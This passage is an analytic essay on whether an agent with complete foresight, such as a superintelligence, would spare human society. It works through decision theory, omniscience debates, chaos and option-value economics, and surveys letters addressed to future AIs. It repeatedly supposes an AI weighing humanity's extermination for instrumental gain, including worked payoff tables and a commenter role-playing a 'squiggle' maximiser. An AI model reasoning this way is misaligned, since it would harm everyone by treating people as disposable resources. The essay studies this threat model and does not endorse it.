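# Would an agent with unlimited foresight keep humans around?

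## The argument from foresight to preservation

The argument from foresight to preservation holds that an agent able to foresee every consequence of its acts would never destroy human society. On this view, nobody could undo the loss, and an agent that saw far enough ahead would refrain because it would foresee that the loss would leave it worse off. People usually imagine the agent as an artificial superintelligence, a machine that outperforms humans at every kind of thinking, but the argument applies equally to any other agent with enough foresight, such as an alien.

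The argument matters because, if it works, foresight alone would lead a very powerful agent to keep people safe, whatever its goals. Otherwise, safety would have to come from the agent's goals or from limits on its power.

In this argument, an agent is quasi-omniscient if it knows what would follow from every act open to it, however far in the future. It need not know in advance which act it will choose. (The word is a label of convenience, not an established term.) Unlimited foresight means knowledge of this kind, and the definition includes nothing about the agent's goals, patience or power. Human society means a working society of living people, with their institutions, knowledge and economy in operation. A sealed archive of DNA and books, or a few hundred people in an enclosure, would save something of humanity but would not meet this definition.

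With those terms fixed, the argument has five premises.

1. The agent foresees all the consequences of each act open to it.
2. An agent with such foresight avoids irreversible losses.
3. Ending human society would be irreversible.
4. Ending it would be a loss by the agent's own standard.
5. The agent would recognise this before it acted.

Therefore the agent keeps human society going.

An irreversible loss is the loss of something valued that the agent could not later restore without giving up more than it would accept. If the agent could easily rebuild human society whenever it liked, premise 3 would fail even though the original people had died. Premise 5 adds to premise 1, even though an agent that foresees everything presumably foresees its own regrets. The agent might act before it acquires its foresight, or it might know that something will happen without seeing why it matters.

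Premise 2 depends on what "loss" means. If it means only that something valued disappears, foresight does not obviously make an agent avoid it. A patient who agrees to the amputation of a gangrenous leg foresees an irreversible loss and accepts it because the alternative is worse. One could instead count an act as a loss only when it leaves the agent worse off on balance than some other act would have. Premise 2 is then close to true by definition, but premise 4 becomes much more demanding. It now requires that ending human society be worse for the agent than sparing it, after counting everything the agent could do with the space, energy and matter that people use.

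### Utility, value and time

Testing the premises requires a few ideas from decision theory and economics. The first two are easier to explain with the paperclip maximiser, a common example in writing on AI risk. It is a fictional machine whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible.

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The paperclip maximiser's function counts only paperclips. The maximiser would prefer a future with 1,000 paperclips and no humans to one with 900 paperclips and a thriving human civilisation, because civilisation adds nothing to the score.

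Expected utility extends this to cases where the agent is unsure what its act will bring about. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an act, *o* is a possible outcome, p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the act, and U(o) is its utility. A machine with an even chance of making 1,000 paperclips or none expects 500, so it prefers that gamble to a certain 400. Quasi-omniscience doesn't change an agent's U, but it lets the agent know the one outcome of each act in advance with probability 1, so the expected utility of an act is just the utility of its outcome.

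An agent can value something for its own sake, which is final value, or as a means to something else, which is instrumental value. Suppose a collector and a dealer each own a copy of the same rare stamp. The collector loves hers for its own sake. The dealer keeps his because he can sell it for money, which is itself a means to whatever he finally cares about. Both lock their stamps in a safe at night, so a visitor could not tell which owner was the collector. Their behavior would differ if a buyer made a good offer or the market for stamps collapsed, because the dealer would no longer have a reason to keep his. An agent could likewise refrain from destroying human society for either kind of reason. If its reason is instrumental, it will protect people only as long as they remain the best available means to its ends.

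Then there is time. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which an agent counts later benefits for less than present ones. A benefit of size B that arrives in *t* years has a present value of

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

where *r* is the rate. At 5 per cent a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives a century from now counts today for about 0.76. At 1 per cent it counts for about 37, and at zero for the full 100. The foresight argument relies on the agent seeing a long-run cost, and the formula separates seeing that cost from minding it. Two agents can agree on every fact about the year 2126 and still disagree, by a factor of more than a hundred, about how much those facts should weigh in a decision now.

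### Whose loss?

Most people find premise 4 obviously true because, by human standards, the end of humanity would be a loss: it would be the end of everyone and everything they might have done. But the argument is supposed to predict what the agent does, and an agent acts on its own utility function. The paperclip maximiser in the example above can foresee every life cut short and every symphony that nobody will write, and it will still choose the option that scores 1,000 over the one that scores 900.

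If people, left alive, would instead help with the work, so that the future with humans contains 1,100 paperclips, the same machine spares them, though it is still indifferent to them. Their extinction is now a loss by its own standard. Only the effect of human survival on the number of paperclips has changed; the moral importance of humanity and the quality of the machine's foresight are the same in both cases. Premise 4 therefore needs the words "by the agent's own standard" to predict behaviour at all.

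Muehlhauser and Bostrom generalize the example in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They argue that a search for the best means can serve any goal, so an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. In their view, people who expect smarter machines to be more moral are projecting human traits onto them, and even among humans, intelligent people can be immoral and unintelligent people thoroughly decent. But their claim is about intelligence, while the foresight argument is about knowledge. Some moral philosophers would reply that an agent that knew everything might also know what is worth wanting, and come to want it. That would support premise 4 on different grounds, but it needs its own argument.

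An agent might keep people for its own reasons and in a state they would hate. The essay *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* acknowledges that preservation by an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could mean anything from a thriving, autonomous humanity to bare subsistence under permanent restriction. Only the better outcomes in that range would satisfy the argument's conclusion as stated above.

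### Where the idea has appeared

The idea that machines would have to keep people is older than computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler argued that machines would need humans to help them reproduce. In 2012 the researcher Kaj Sotala was drafting a survey of responses to the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He had very few examples, including Butler's, for a category called "They Will Need Us", and publicly asked for more.

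Sotala wanted arguments that destroying humans would mean "losing something essentially irreplaceable". He excluded economists' arguments that AIs would do better by trading with people than by destroying them, which he already had enough of. The distinction is useful because a trading partner is valuable only until a cheaper supplier turns up, which can't happen with something irreplaceable.

The replies were mixed. One person relayed a remark by the novelist Vernor Vinge that humans would serve as a kind of backup, because if all the machines disappeared, people would in time build them again. Another expected many superintelligences to preserve their own history and study it closely to learn what kinds of aliens they might one day meet. Several doubted that any good argument of this type existed. One pointed out that an AI could need humans and kill them anyway, and another that an AI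 might treat the humans it needs badly.

The category "They Will Need Us" does not seem to have survived as a heading. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), the survey that Sotala later published with Roman Yampolskiy, lists the societal responses it covers as doing nothing, integrating AGIs with society, regulating research, merging with machines and relinquishing research. The closest heading covers the view that the risk is small and calls for no action. Under it, Sotala and Yampolskiy report opinions such as the view that machines would have no particular motive to act against people. This is a weaker claim, because an agent with no motive to harm humans may also have no motive to help them, while an agent that needed them would. The omission is mildly telling, since Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser, in *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, had said they would try to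 cover all the major proposals made up to then.

Turchin (2017) revived the idea in *Message to Any Future AI*, a text addressed to AIs themselves. It sets out about forty arguments meant to persuade an AI with any goal, even maximising paperclips, that exterminating humanity is against its interests. Many of them work like Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous reward justifies a modest stake. For instance, the AI might be inside a simulation that tests its conduct, and it would give up little by sparing humans because, on Turchin's estimate, the atoms in their bodies are worth next to nothing to it. He thought that publishing the text raised humanity's chances of survival by roughly 1 per cent.

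Turchin (2021), in a longer version of *Message to Any Future AI*, traces the practice of writing to future AIs to 2007, when Rolf Nelson promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, he would have it run simulated copies of hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A hostile AI that knew of the promise could never be sure its own world was real. The longer version also contains the passages closest to the foresight argument. Turchin reasons that destroying humanity would close off every option that involves people, whereas an AI that spares humanity could still destroy it later. He therefore advises the AI to postpone all irreversible acts at least until it has finished improving itself and built a complete model of the universe.

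That advice is for an agent that still has things to find out. In an exchange about the 2017 text, Turchin said he was addressing a "Young AI", one already above human level but still improving itself and far from omnipotent. He tells the Young AI to wait for a model that a quasi-omniscient agent has in effect already finished, so the quasi-omniscient agent would need some other reason to hold back.

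The best-known successor is a 2023 open letter by James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller to a future superintelligence. They mostly assume that it is indifferent to people and could use their atoms for something else, so nearly all the reasons they give for sparing humanity are instrumental. Respect for property might reassure other AIs, and kindness to humans might reassure aliens. In a passage that draws on Turchin, they add that sparing humanity keeps an option open for an agent that can expect to learn more. Here too, the agent spares humans because of what it does not know. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* also relies on uncertainty. Its whole case is conditional on the AI being unsure whether aliens, alien AIs or simulators will one day judge its behaviour, and it argues for no more than a temporary reprieve.

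A second group of arguments starts from curiosity. In a July 2023 talk about his new company xAI, Elon Musk said he wanted its models to be "maximally curious". He thought such an AI would be pro-humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence (Fortune, 2023). *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, a critical essay by Scott Alexander, quotes him making the same comparison between Earth and Mars. Musk's version builds a preference for interesting things into the agent's utility function from the start, then relies on people to satisfy it.

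*AI Needs Us?* tries to supply the missing step, from an interest in humans to a need for living ones. The essay uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Some data have no description shorter than themselves, and a human life may be like that. If so, an AI that wanted to know as much as possible could never replace people with a model of them and would have to keep the originals to observe. One commenter objected that such an AI would have just as good a reason to turn humans into computers, because the only way to learn further digits of pi is to compute them. The essay's author answered that a superintelligence must prefer more complex subjects to less complex ones, which is a further assumption about what the agent values.

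This line of thought also fits awkwardly with premise 1. *AI Needs Us?* bases its case for sparing people on the assumption that even a superintelligence cannot predict them. A quasi-omniscient agent can predict them, at least as far as its own choices affect them, so it does not need to let them live to find out what they would do. None of these writers makes complete foresight the reason for sparing humanity. They mostly appeal to what the agent has yet to learn, whereas the foresight argument has to reach the same conclusion starting from complete foresight.

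### Which premise each section tests

The discussion starts with premise 1 and explains what unlimited foresight is and what it leaves open. The section on caution from uncertainty covers premise 2, including whether the standard reasons for avoiding irreversible acts still apply to an agent with nothing left to learn. Premise 3 depends on whether human society would be irreplaceable to such an agent.

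Two sections cover premise 4. The first is on whether knowing everything changes what an agent wants, and the second is on what the agent would give up by keeping humans and what could replace them. Between them is a case from natural resource economics in which a fully informed owner chooses extinction, which returns to premise 2 with discounting included. Premise 5 concerns whether the agent would recognise the value of human society before it was too late. The section on what foresight does when humans can respond then drops an assumption behind all five premises, that only the agent makes choices.

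## What unlimited foresight is and what it leaves open

Under Premise 1, the agent foresees all the consequences of each act open to it. Philosophers, economists and logicians each have a similar-sounding idea of complete knowledge, but their ideas differ in what the agent knows and in whether it could use that knowledge to choose.

### Complete knowledge of what?

Philosophers of religion usually take omniscience to be knowledge of every truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* defines a being S as omniscient if, for every proposition p, if p is true then S knows p. Such a being would know the number of hairs on Caesar's head, next year's weather and everything it will ever do.

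The definition may be too strong. Patrick Grim argued in 1988 that there is no set of all truths. If there were such a set, T, we could choose any truth in it. For each subset of T, there would then be a separate truth about whether the chosen truth belongs to that subset. By Cantor's theorem, a set always has more subsets than members, so there would be more truths than T contains. Alvin Plantinga replied that a being could know every truth even if no set contains them all. The foresight argument doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it requires only the truths about the agent's acts that affect the agent's utility.

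Perfect foresight in economics is much narrower. *Asset Pricing Under Imperfect Foresight*, by Bossaerts, Fattinger and colleagues, defines it as the ability to predict equilibrium prices, at which supply matches demand, in all future contingencies. Economists who use the assumption usually apply it to everyone in the model, so that people's plans fit together. In the economies described in *Price expectations in neo-Walrasian equilibrium models* (Fratini, Levrero and Ravagnani, 2017), for example, all agents predict future prices exactly. If a farmer instead plants wheat because he expects a high price and a baker hires staff because she expects a low one, at least one of them will have to change plans. Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) recounts that the assumption seemed wildly unrealistic because it appeared to credit ordinary people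 with remarkable powers of prediction.

A trader with perfect foresight could be ignorant of nearly everything except prices. In a competitive market, his trades are also too small to move prices, so he doesn't need to know how the world would differ if he acted otherwise. An agent deciding whether to destroy human society does need to know how its choice would change the world.

Logical omniscience is different again. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* (Rasmussen 2015) describes it as knowing all the logical consequences of what one knows. It is a side effect of the usual way of modelling knowledge, in which an agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible (*Epistemic Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If p is true in all of those worlds and q follows from p, then q is true in all of them too, so the agent knows q without having to deduce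 it. A logically omniscient agent that knew only the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win, which nobody has worked out, but it would not know whether it was raining.

The closest match to the foresight in premise 1 comes from sixteenth-century theology. The Jesuit Luis de Molina wanted to explain how God could plan history and still leave people free. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge*, the theory holds that God knows all necessary truths and all possibilities by his own nature, whatever he decides. He knows what will actually happen because he knows his own will, so this knowledge depends on his decision. Middle knowledge lies between these two and covers what any free creature would do in any circumstances. For example, God might know that a certain woman would accept if a certain man proposed, even if he never does. Adams (1991),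 a critic of the theory, says that on this view such facts are data that God takes into account in deciding what to do.

A quasi-omniscient agent's foresight also consists of conditionals, at least one for each available act, which the agent knows before it chooses. These conditionals cover storms and viruses as well as people, so the agent's foresight is broader than middle knowledge in the strict sense.

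It also inherits a difficulty, because some philosophers doubt that such conditionals are true or false at all. In David Lewis's example, nothing seems to settle whether Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi French if the two composers had been compatriots. Molina's defenders answer that either composer's nationality could have changed in that case, whereas a woman who receives a proposal either accepts or doesn't. Critics also ask what could make it true in advance that she would accept, if she is really free to do either. If nothing could, then the most any agent could know about people is how likely they are to do one thing or another. The foresight argument has to assume that there is a fact about how people would respond to each of the agent's acts.

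### Patience, power, good values and self-knowledge

Unlimited foresight doesn't include many of the qualities people often read into it. An innkeeper on a volcanic island could know everything that would follow from each thing he could do and still lack those qualities.

He knows that the volcano will erupt in thirty years and that he can't prevent it. A warning would save forty of his neighbours but cost him a season's trade, and he prefers the trade. If he spent 1,000 on an orchard today, it would bring in 10,000 in twenty-five years. He discounts at 10 per cent a year, so that income is worth only about 923 to him now, and he keeps his money. At 5 per cent it would be worth about 2,950, and he would plant the trees. He doesn't yet know whether he will take Friday's ferry to the mainland, because he hasn't finished weighing the two outcomes.

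So the innkeeper has complete foresight but lacks power, good values, patience and knowledge of his own next move. He makes none of his choices because he is mistaken about their consequences, and learning more about consequences wouldn't change them. Whether knowing every consequence would make him care about his neighbours is a separate question.

Theologians also distinguish between these qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists omniscience, omnipotence and perfect goodness as separate attributes of God. It also reports Yujin Nagasawa's suggestion that a perfect being might not know everything, if knowing everything would leave it with less power or benevolence. His suggestion makes sense only if a being can have one of the three without the others.

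A quasi-omniscient agent has to know which acts are its own, even though it doesn't know which of them it will perform. If Jones were in hospital with amnesia, he might read in a newspaper that Jones is in hospital and still not know that *he* is in hospital. Similarly, an agent could have a complete description of the world, including what would follow from each of some machine's acts, without knowing that it was that machine. It couldn't then use what it knew to choose what to do.

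### Could an agent that knew everything make a choice?

That omission is intentional and answers an old objection that nobody can sensibly deliberate about whether to do something he already knows he will do. A fully omniscient being knows all its future acts, so it has nothing left to deliberate about. If the objection also applied to quasi-omniscience, the agent in premise 1 couldn't exist, and asking whether it would spare anyone would be pointless.

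Kapitan (1994), in *The Incompatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*, bases his version on what he calls a principle of least effort. He claims that someone intends to do something only if they feel that the effort is needed, that it has a chance of success and that the matter is still open. Seeing the matter as open means admitting some ignorance about the future. An omniscient being has no such ignorance, so it can't intend anything, and Kapitan concludes that it can't be an agent.

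He was defending an argument that Hunt (1992) had already attacked in *Omniprescient Agency*. As Hunt presents it, an agent must at some time acquire an intention, can acquire one only for an act it regards as open, and can regard an act as open only if it doesn't know whether it will perform it.

Hunt denies that intentions have to be acquired. If a man takes an umbrella because he believes it is raining and wants to stay dry, those reasons make the act intentional, no matter when he began to intend it. If the handle catches in his pocket on the way out, he also takes the umbrella, but not intentionally. God could therefore have had all his intentions from eternity. That may be enough for a theologian, but it is less help with an artificial agent, which has not existed from eternity.

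Hunt also denies that openness requires ignorance, and this reply applies to any agent. A teacher who has decided to fail a student but hasn't yet entered the mark believes both that he will fail the student and that he could still pass him. Hunt compares the view that openness requires ignorance to an argument that people in London are said to have made during the bombing of 1940. They argued that a bomb either will kill you or won't, so there is no point in taking precautions, which are useless in the first case and unnecessary in the second. The mistake is to infer that something *must* happen from the fact that it *will*. Aquinas had found the same mistake in an argument about God's foreknowledge. Necessarily, if God foreknows that someone will do a thing, that person will do it, but it doesn't follow that the person does it of necessity.

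The teacher, however, knows what he will do because he has decided to do it. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, accepts that such knowledge is harmless because it comes from deliberation. The trouble comes from knowledge that has another source, such as a brain scan, a psychological law or an oracle. An omniscient agent would have overwhelming evidence of this kind about every act it would ever perform, and would be certain what it would do. Baker argues that such an agent would be right to reason like a fatalist. Let p be the proposition that it will perform a particular act.

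1. The agent is certain of p on evidence that does not depend on its own decision, so it can't give up the belief at will.
2. It knows that it will perform the act only by deciding to.
3. A rational agent can't decide on an alternative while it remains certain that it will do p.
4. So it can't decide on any alternative, and an act that an agent can't decide on is not in its power.

Hence p → □p, where □p means that p holds in every future the agent can bring about. Whatever this agent will do is therefore inevitable.

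Step 3 is the most open to attack, because deciding against its own certainty might be irrational for the agent but not impossible. Baker replies that people can hold incoherent attitudes only because of wishful thinking, rage and similar defects, which a perfectly rational agent doesn't have. This is plausible for the perfect agent he describes, but it makes the result depend heavily on the agent being perfect.

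Knowing the consequences of each possible act avoids the problem, because the agent does not know p when it starts to deliberate. The paperclip maximiser knows that it would get 900 paperclips by sparing people and 1,000 by destroying them, but it can't tell from either fact what it will do. It knows which act it will perform only after it compares the numbers and decides. That knowledge comes from its own decision, which is the kind that Baker accepts. Molina's God is in the same position. Freddoso (1998), in *Molinism*, describes middle knowledge as knowledge that God has prior to his own free decrees.

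Baker replies to this too, arguing that an agent can't be ignorant *only* of its own future acts, because other facts entail them. The laws of physics and the present state of the agent's brain would together entail them, and its character, beliefs and motives might too. If the agent knows those facts, it must either infer what it will do or irrationally fail to.

He is right, and the definition has to be weakened slightly. A quasi-omniscient agent must also lack some facts about its own workings, or lack the logical omniscience to see at once what they imply. The second gap is easy to imagine in a machine. If it can predict its decision only by running the calculation that produces the decision, then predicting and deliberating are the same process. The agent must also be ignorant of other people's forecasts of its choice, such as a rival's infallible prediction in a sealed envelope.

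The consequences of sparing human society today depend partly on what the agent does later, such as whether it destroys that society in fifty years. One way to handle this is to count a complete plan as a single act. "Spare human society for good" and "spare it for fifty years and then destroy it" are then different options, and the agent chooses between them knowing the consequences of each. It knows what it will do later because it has already decided, at least if it can rely on itself to keep to the plan.

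These gaps barely weaken the foresight argument. The missing facts are all about which act the agent will choose. The agent still knows what would happen to the oceans, the economy and every living person under each option. Baker criticizes a more ambitious kind of theory, such as Michael Smith's, which explains what a person has reason to do in terms of what a perfectly rational, omniscient version of her would choose or advise. Such a theory can't set some facts aside as irrelevant, because it is supposed to explain what relevance is. The foresight argument is only meant to predict what an agent would do, so it can leave out the missing facts.

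### How far ahead a physical agent could see

Even if the idea of a quasi-omniscient agent is coherent, no physical agent may be able to live up to it. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error of e₀, then after time *t* the error is about

e(t) = e₀ × exp(λt)

where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, E. Setting e(t) equal to E and solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon:

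T = (1/λ) × ln(E / e₀)

The logarithm is bad news for the forecaster. Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every day, so that λ is about 0.69 per day, and that an error of one degree is tolerable. (The doubling time is invented to keep the sums simple.)

| Initial error, in degrees | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 10 days |
| 0.000001 | about 20 days |
| 10⁻¹² | about 40 days |
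| 10⁻¹¹⁰ | about a year |

Squaring the precision of the initial measurement, from a thousandth of a degree to a millionth, only doubles how far ahead a forecast can reach. Forecasting a whole year would require an initial error with 109 zeros after the decimal point, far smaller than any thermometer could achieve.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue that there are limits to what intelligence can achieve. They start from Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. They answer that even if this is true, approximate knowledge of the present does not give approximate knowledge of the distant future. Some error always remains, because instruments have limited precision, computers round their numbers, and quantum physics guarantees some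 uncertainty at the atomic scale. Chaos can amplify that uncertainty until it affects things large enough to see. In weather forecasting, they say, simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess based on the historical climate of the place.

Heninger and Johnson accept that some things about a chaotic system can be predicted. In simple cases a forecaster can still predict the statistics, much as one can expect July to be warmer than January without knowing the weather on the 14th. In more complicated cases the statistics themselves change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson also report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. They say it is partly unsolved whether the brain as a whole does so, but they think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. That would make it harder to manipulate people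 and to foresee what a society of eight billion of them would do if an agent let it live.

The essay drew a good deal of criticism on the forum LessWrong, where it was posted as *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. One commenter complained that it merged the claim that a superintelligence would not be omniscient with the separate claim that it would have little room to outperform humans. The commenter accepted the first and rejected the second, and imagined an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead, but it would still be far more capable than all of humanity.

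Another commenter pointed out that acting well often doesn't require much prediction. A good pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it, and people cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever comes. Commenters also debated whether chaos might help an agent, since a tiny push in the right place can have large effects later. The reply was that the agent would have to keep pushing, and that other agents could push back.

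The commenters are right that chaos does little to limit how powerful an agent could be, but Heninger and Johnson have a strong case that it limits foresight. A pinball player can keep control of the ball for an hour without foreseeing where it would have gone otherwise. Premise 1 requires an agent to know the outcome of every option, including those in which it leaves human society to run itself.

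### What "quasi" has to concede

The word "quasi" therefore covers two limits on foresight. The first is that an agent that makes choices can't know in advance which act it will choose, or both know and combine the facts from which it could work this out. Any agent that deliberates needs this gap, and the definition already allows for it. The second limit, from chaos, is more damaging because it affects what the agent can foresee about the consequences of its acts. A real agent would have probabilities for much of what it foresaw, and only long-run averages for some things. Strictly speaking, premise 1 is probably false of any agent that could be built.

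A real agent, with limited foresight, would also know much more about what it would get by destroying people than about what it would get by sparing them, because most of the uncertainty is about what a surviving society would do, including its inventions, elections and wars.

Rejecting the foresight argument at this point would be easy but not very informative, because a defender could say that the agent only needs to see far enough ahead. If a critic described an agent that destroyed human society despite having fifty years of foresight, the defender could answer that a hundred years would have changed its mind. The defender can't give that answer if we assume complete foresight. If an agent that knows every consequence with probability 1 would still destroy human society under some goals or discount rates, more foresight can't be the remedy.

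The idealisation also helps by excluding restraint that comes from what an agent has yet to learn, which is the kind Turchin urged on his Young AI. Such restraint would be no evidence that foresight protects anyone. Real agents have things to learn, so a conclusion about the idealised agent doesn't automatically apply to them.

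## Caution that comes from uncertainty

Premise 2 is that an agent with complete foresight avoids irreversible losses. The premise is appealing because people have good reason to be careful with acts they can't undo. Someone who is unsure about a tattoo is wise to wait a year, since by then she may no longer want it. But if she already knew how she would feel about it for the rest of her life, she would learn nothing by waiting.

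Economists formalized this kind of caution in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, separately, studied whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and nobody yet knows what the area will be worth intact. They found that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for leaving it alone. This is probably the best support premise 2 could have, so it matters what the result depends on.

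### Preserve or convert

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) sets out the model in two periods. In the first, an owner either preserves a forest (x₁ = 0) or converts it to farmland (x₁ = 1). If he preserves it, he makes the same choice again in the second period (x₂ = 0 or 1). Conversion is permanent, so if x₁ = 1, then x₂ = 1. His benefit is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, where θ is a fact he doesn't know at the start, such as whether a plant in the forest contains a useful drug.

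The value of preserving the forest depends on what he will know and be able to do afterwards. If he will learn θ before he chooses again, the value is

V^l(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

where E is the expected value over θ, and the maximum is over x₂. (The *l* stands for learning and is not an exponent.) If he can postpone the decision but will learn nothing in the meantime, he has to pick a single x₂ to cover every possible θ:

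V^p(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

If he has to decide now or never, preserving the forest means preserving it in both periods:

V^n(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

Converting the forest now has the same value in every case, because it leaves him nothing more to decide:

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]

A simple cost-benefit analysis compares converting now with never converting. The difference is the net present value of conversion, NPV = V(1) − V^n(0), and the usual advice is to convert if it is positive. That advice overlooks two benefits of waiting. The quasi-option value is the value of learning before the irreversible choice, given that he has postponed it:

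QOV = V^l(0) − V^p(0)

The simple option value is what he gains from being able to convert later, even if he learns nothing:

SOV = V^p(0) − V^n(0)

The advantage of waiting over converting now is then

V^l(0) − V(1) = [V^l(0) − V^n(0)] − [V(1) − V^n(0)] = QOV + SOV − NPV

so an owner who expects to learn should convert now only if NPV > QOV + SOV.

The quasi-option value is never negative. An owner who learns θ can still do what he would have done without learning it, so V^l(0) is at least as large as V^p(0).

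### The same choice with and without knowledge

Suppose that an agent could clear away human society and use the land and energy for its own purposes. Converting yields 5 now and 10 later. Preserving society yields nothing now. Later it yields 200 with a probability of 4 per cent, perhaps because people turn out to be able to do something the agent badly needs, and otherwise it yields nothing. If the agent has preserved society so far, it can still convert in the second period and collect the 10. (The numbers are invented, and they already include any discounting.)

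| Plan | Expected value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Convert now | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Preserve for good | 0.04 × 200 = 8 |
| Wait, then choose without having learned anything | the larger of 8 and 10 = 10 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 0.04 × 200 + 0.96 × 10 = 17.6 |

An agent that will never learn what people are worth converts at once, because that yields 15, compared with 8 from preserving them for good and 10 from converting later. If the agent will learn the answer by the second period, it waits, because waiting then yields 17.6. In terms of the rule, the net present value is 15 − 8 = 7, the simple option value is 10 − 8 = 2 and the quasi-option value is 17.6 − 10 = 7.6. Converting at once would require a net present value above 2 + 7.6 = 9.6.

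The agent that waits spares people for now because destroying them might be a serious mistake. It cares no more about people than the agent that doesn't wait, and it rates their usefulness just as low. It puts the probability that it will destroy them in the second period at 96 per cent.

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In this example, the prospect of learning raises the agent's best expected payoff from 15 to 17.6, so the information is worth 2.6. The quasi-option value is larger because it compares waiting and learning with waiting without learning, an option the agent would never have chosen.

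A positive quasi-option value also doesn't mean that the agent should wait. If converting now yielded 8 in the first period instead of 5, the quasi-option value would still be 7.6, but the agent would convert at once, because that would yield 18, against 17.6 for waiting. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) found that another economist had mistaken the quasi-option value for the whole net benefit of preservation. They point out that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that irreversible acts are always wrong, only that irreversibility lowers the benefits to be weighed against the costs.

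Even for people, who have plenty to learn, the size of this effect varies a lot. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary considerations such as the forest's value to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the chance to learn more before committing accounted for over 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay, though the sample was only 158 people. According to the OECD chapter, quasi-option value should not be counted as one more kind of value that a forest has, like its timber. It depends on what the decision-maker doesn't know, so two owners of the same forest can have different quasi-option values for it.

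### An agent that already knows

An owner who knows everything has a quasi-option value of zero. Suppose that the agent knows from the start that θ has the value θ₀. Then θ₀ has probability 1, and the expected value of anything that depends on θ is just its value at θ₀. The expectation drops out of both definitions:

V^l(0) = u₁(0) + max u₂(0, x₂, θ₀) = V^p(0)

Hence QOV = V^l(0) − V^p(0) = 0. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the pay-offs or on how permanent the conversion is. Even if a loss were total and permanent, an agent that knew its value in advance would have no quasi-option value to protect.

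In the example, the informed agent knows whether people will be worth 200 or nothing. If they will be worth 200, it preserves them. If they will be worth nothing, it converts them at once, because converting now yields 15 and waiting yields at most 10. If 4 per cent was the right probability, it converts them in 96 of every 100 such cases. The uncertain agent destroys people just as often, but one period later.

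An agent that doesn't yet know which case it is in would expect to gain from being given complete knowledge. Its expected value would be 0.04 × 200 + 0.96 × 15 = 22.4, compared with 17.6 if it had to wait for the answer. The extra 4.8 comes entirely from not having to spare people while it finds out.

Complete foresight therefore removes the usual support for premise 2. The premise still holds if a "loss" means an act that leaves the agent worse off on balance, but an informed agent also avoids reversible acts of that kind. So irreversibility no longer makes a difference, and the argument depends entirely on premise 4.

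A defender can't appeal to ordinary risk aversion instead, because an agent that knows the outcome of every act faces no risk. Most people would refuse to bet their house on a coin toss, even at slightly favourable odds, but they don't know how the coin will land. The agent may not know in advance which act it will choose, but that gives it no reason to wait, because it knows the pay-off of each.

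Simple option value can remain even when an agent knows everything. A forester who knows exactly how fast her trees will grow may still leave them standing for twenty years because they will then be worth more as timber. Likewise, a fully informed agent might keep people safe for two centuries and then get rid of them, because it knows that converting the planet will be more profitable by that time.

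Real agents have limited foresight. Such an agent might be able to find out what a society will invent or discover only by letting it run, so letting it run would have some quasi-option value. This protects the society only if the agent expects to learn something that could change its choice. As the OECD chapter notes, delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. In the example, the agent that will never learn is as uncertain as the one that waits, but it converts at once.

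### Pleading with an agent that is still learning

The 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence makes the same argument without algebra. It argues that an AI planning to turn planet-sized masses into computers must expect to know far more later than it does now, so it should value keeping its options open. The letter concedes that the AI might be able to bring humanity back, but questions whether destroying and reviving people would take fewer resources than leaving them alone. If the AI is determined to kill everyone anyway, the letter asks it to at least make sure first that it could reverse the decision.

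They also apply the argument to the AI's own goals. Training might have given the AI aims it doesn't fully understand, or the AI might have hidden some of its aims from itself for strategic reasons. So they ask the AI to hold off until it is extremely confident that it knows what it wants.

One commenter answered in the role of an AI that wants only to make "squiggles", a meaningless shape. This AI would probably keep humans around in some form for a while, because keeping them would take few resources and they might prove useful in a way it hadn't thought of. But its first priority would be to work out the best strategy, and it would soon be able to consider everything. It warned people not to expect its uncertainty to save them for long, unless keeping them really was better for making squiggles.

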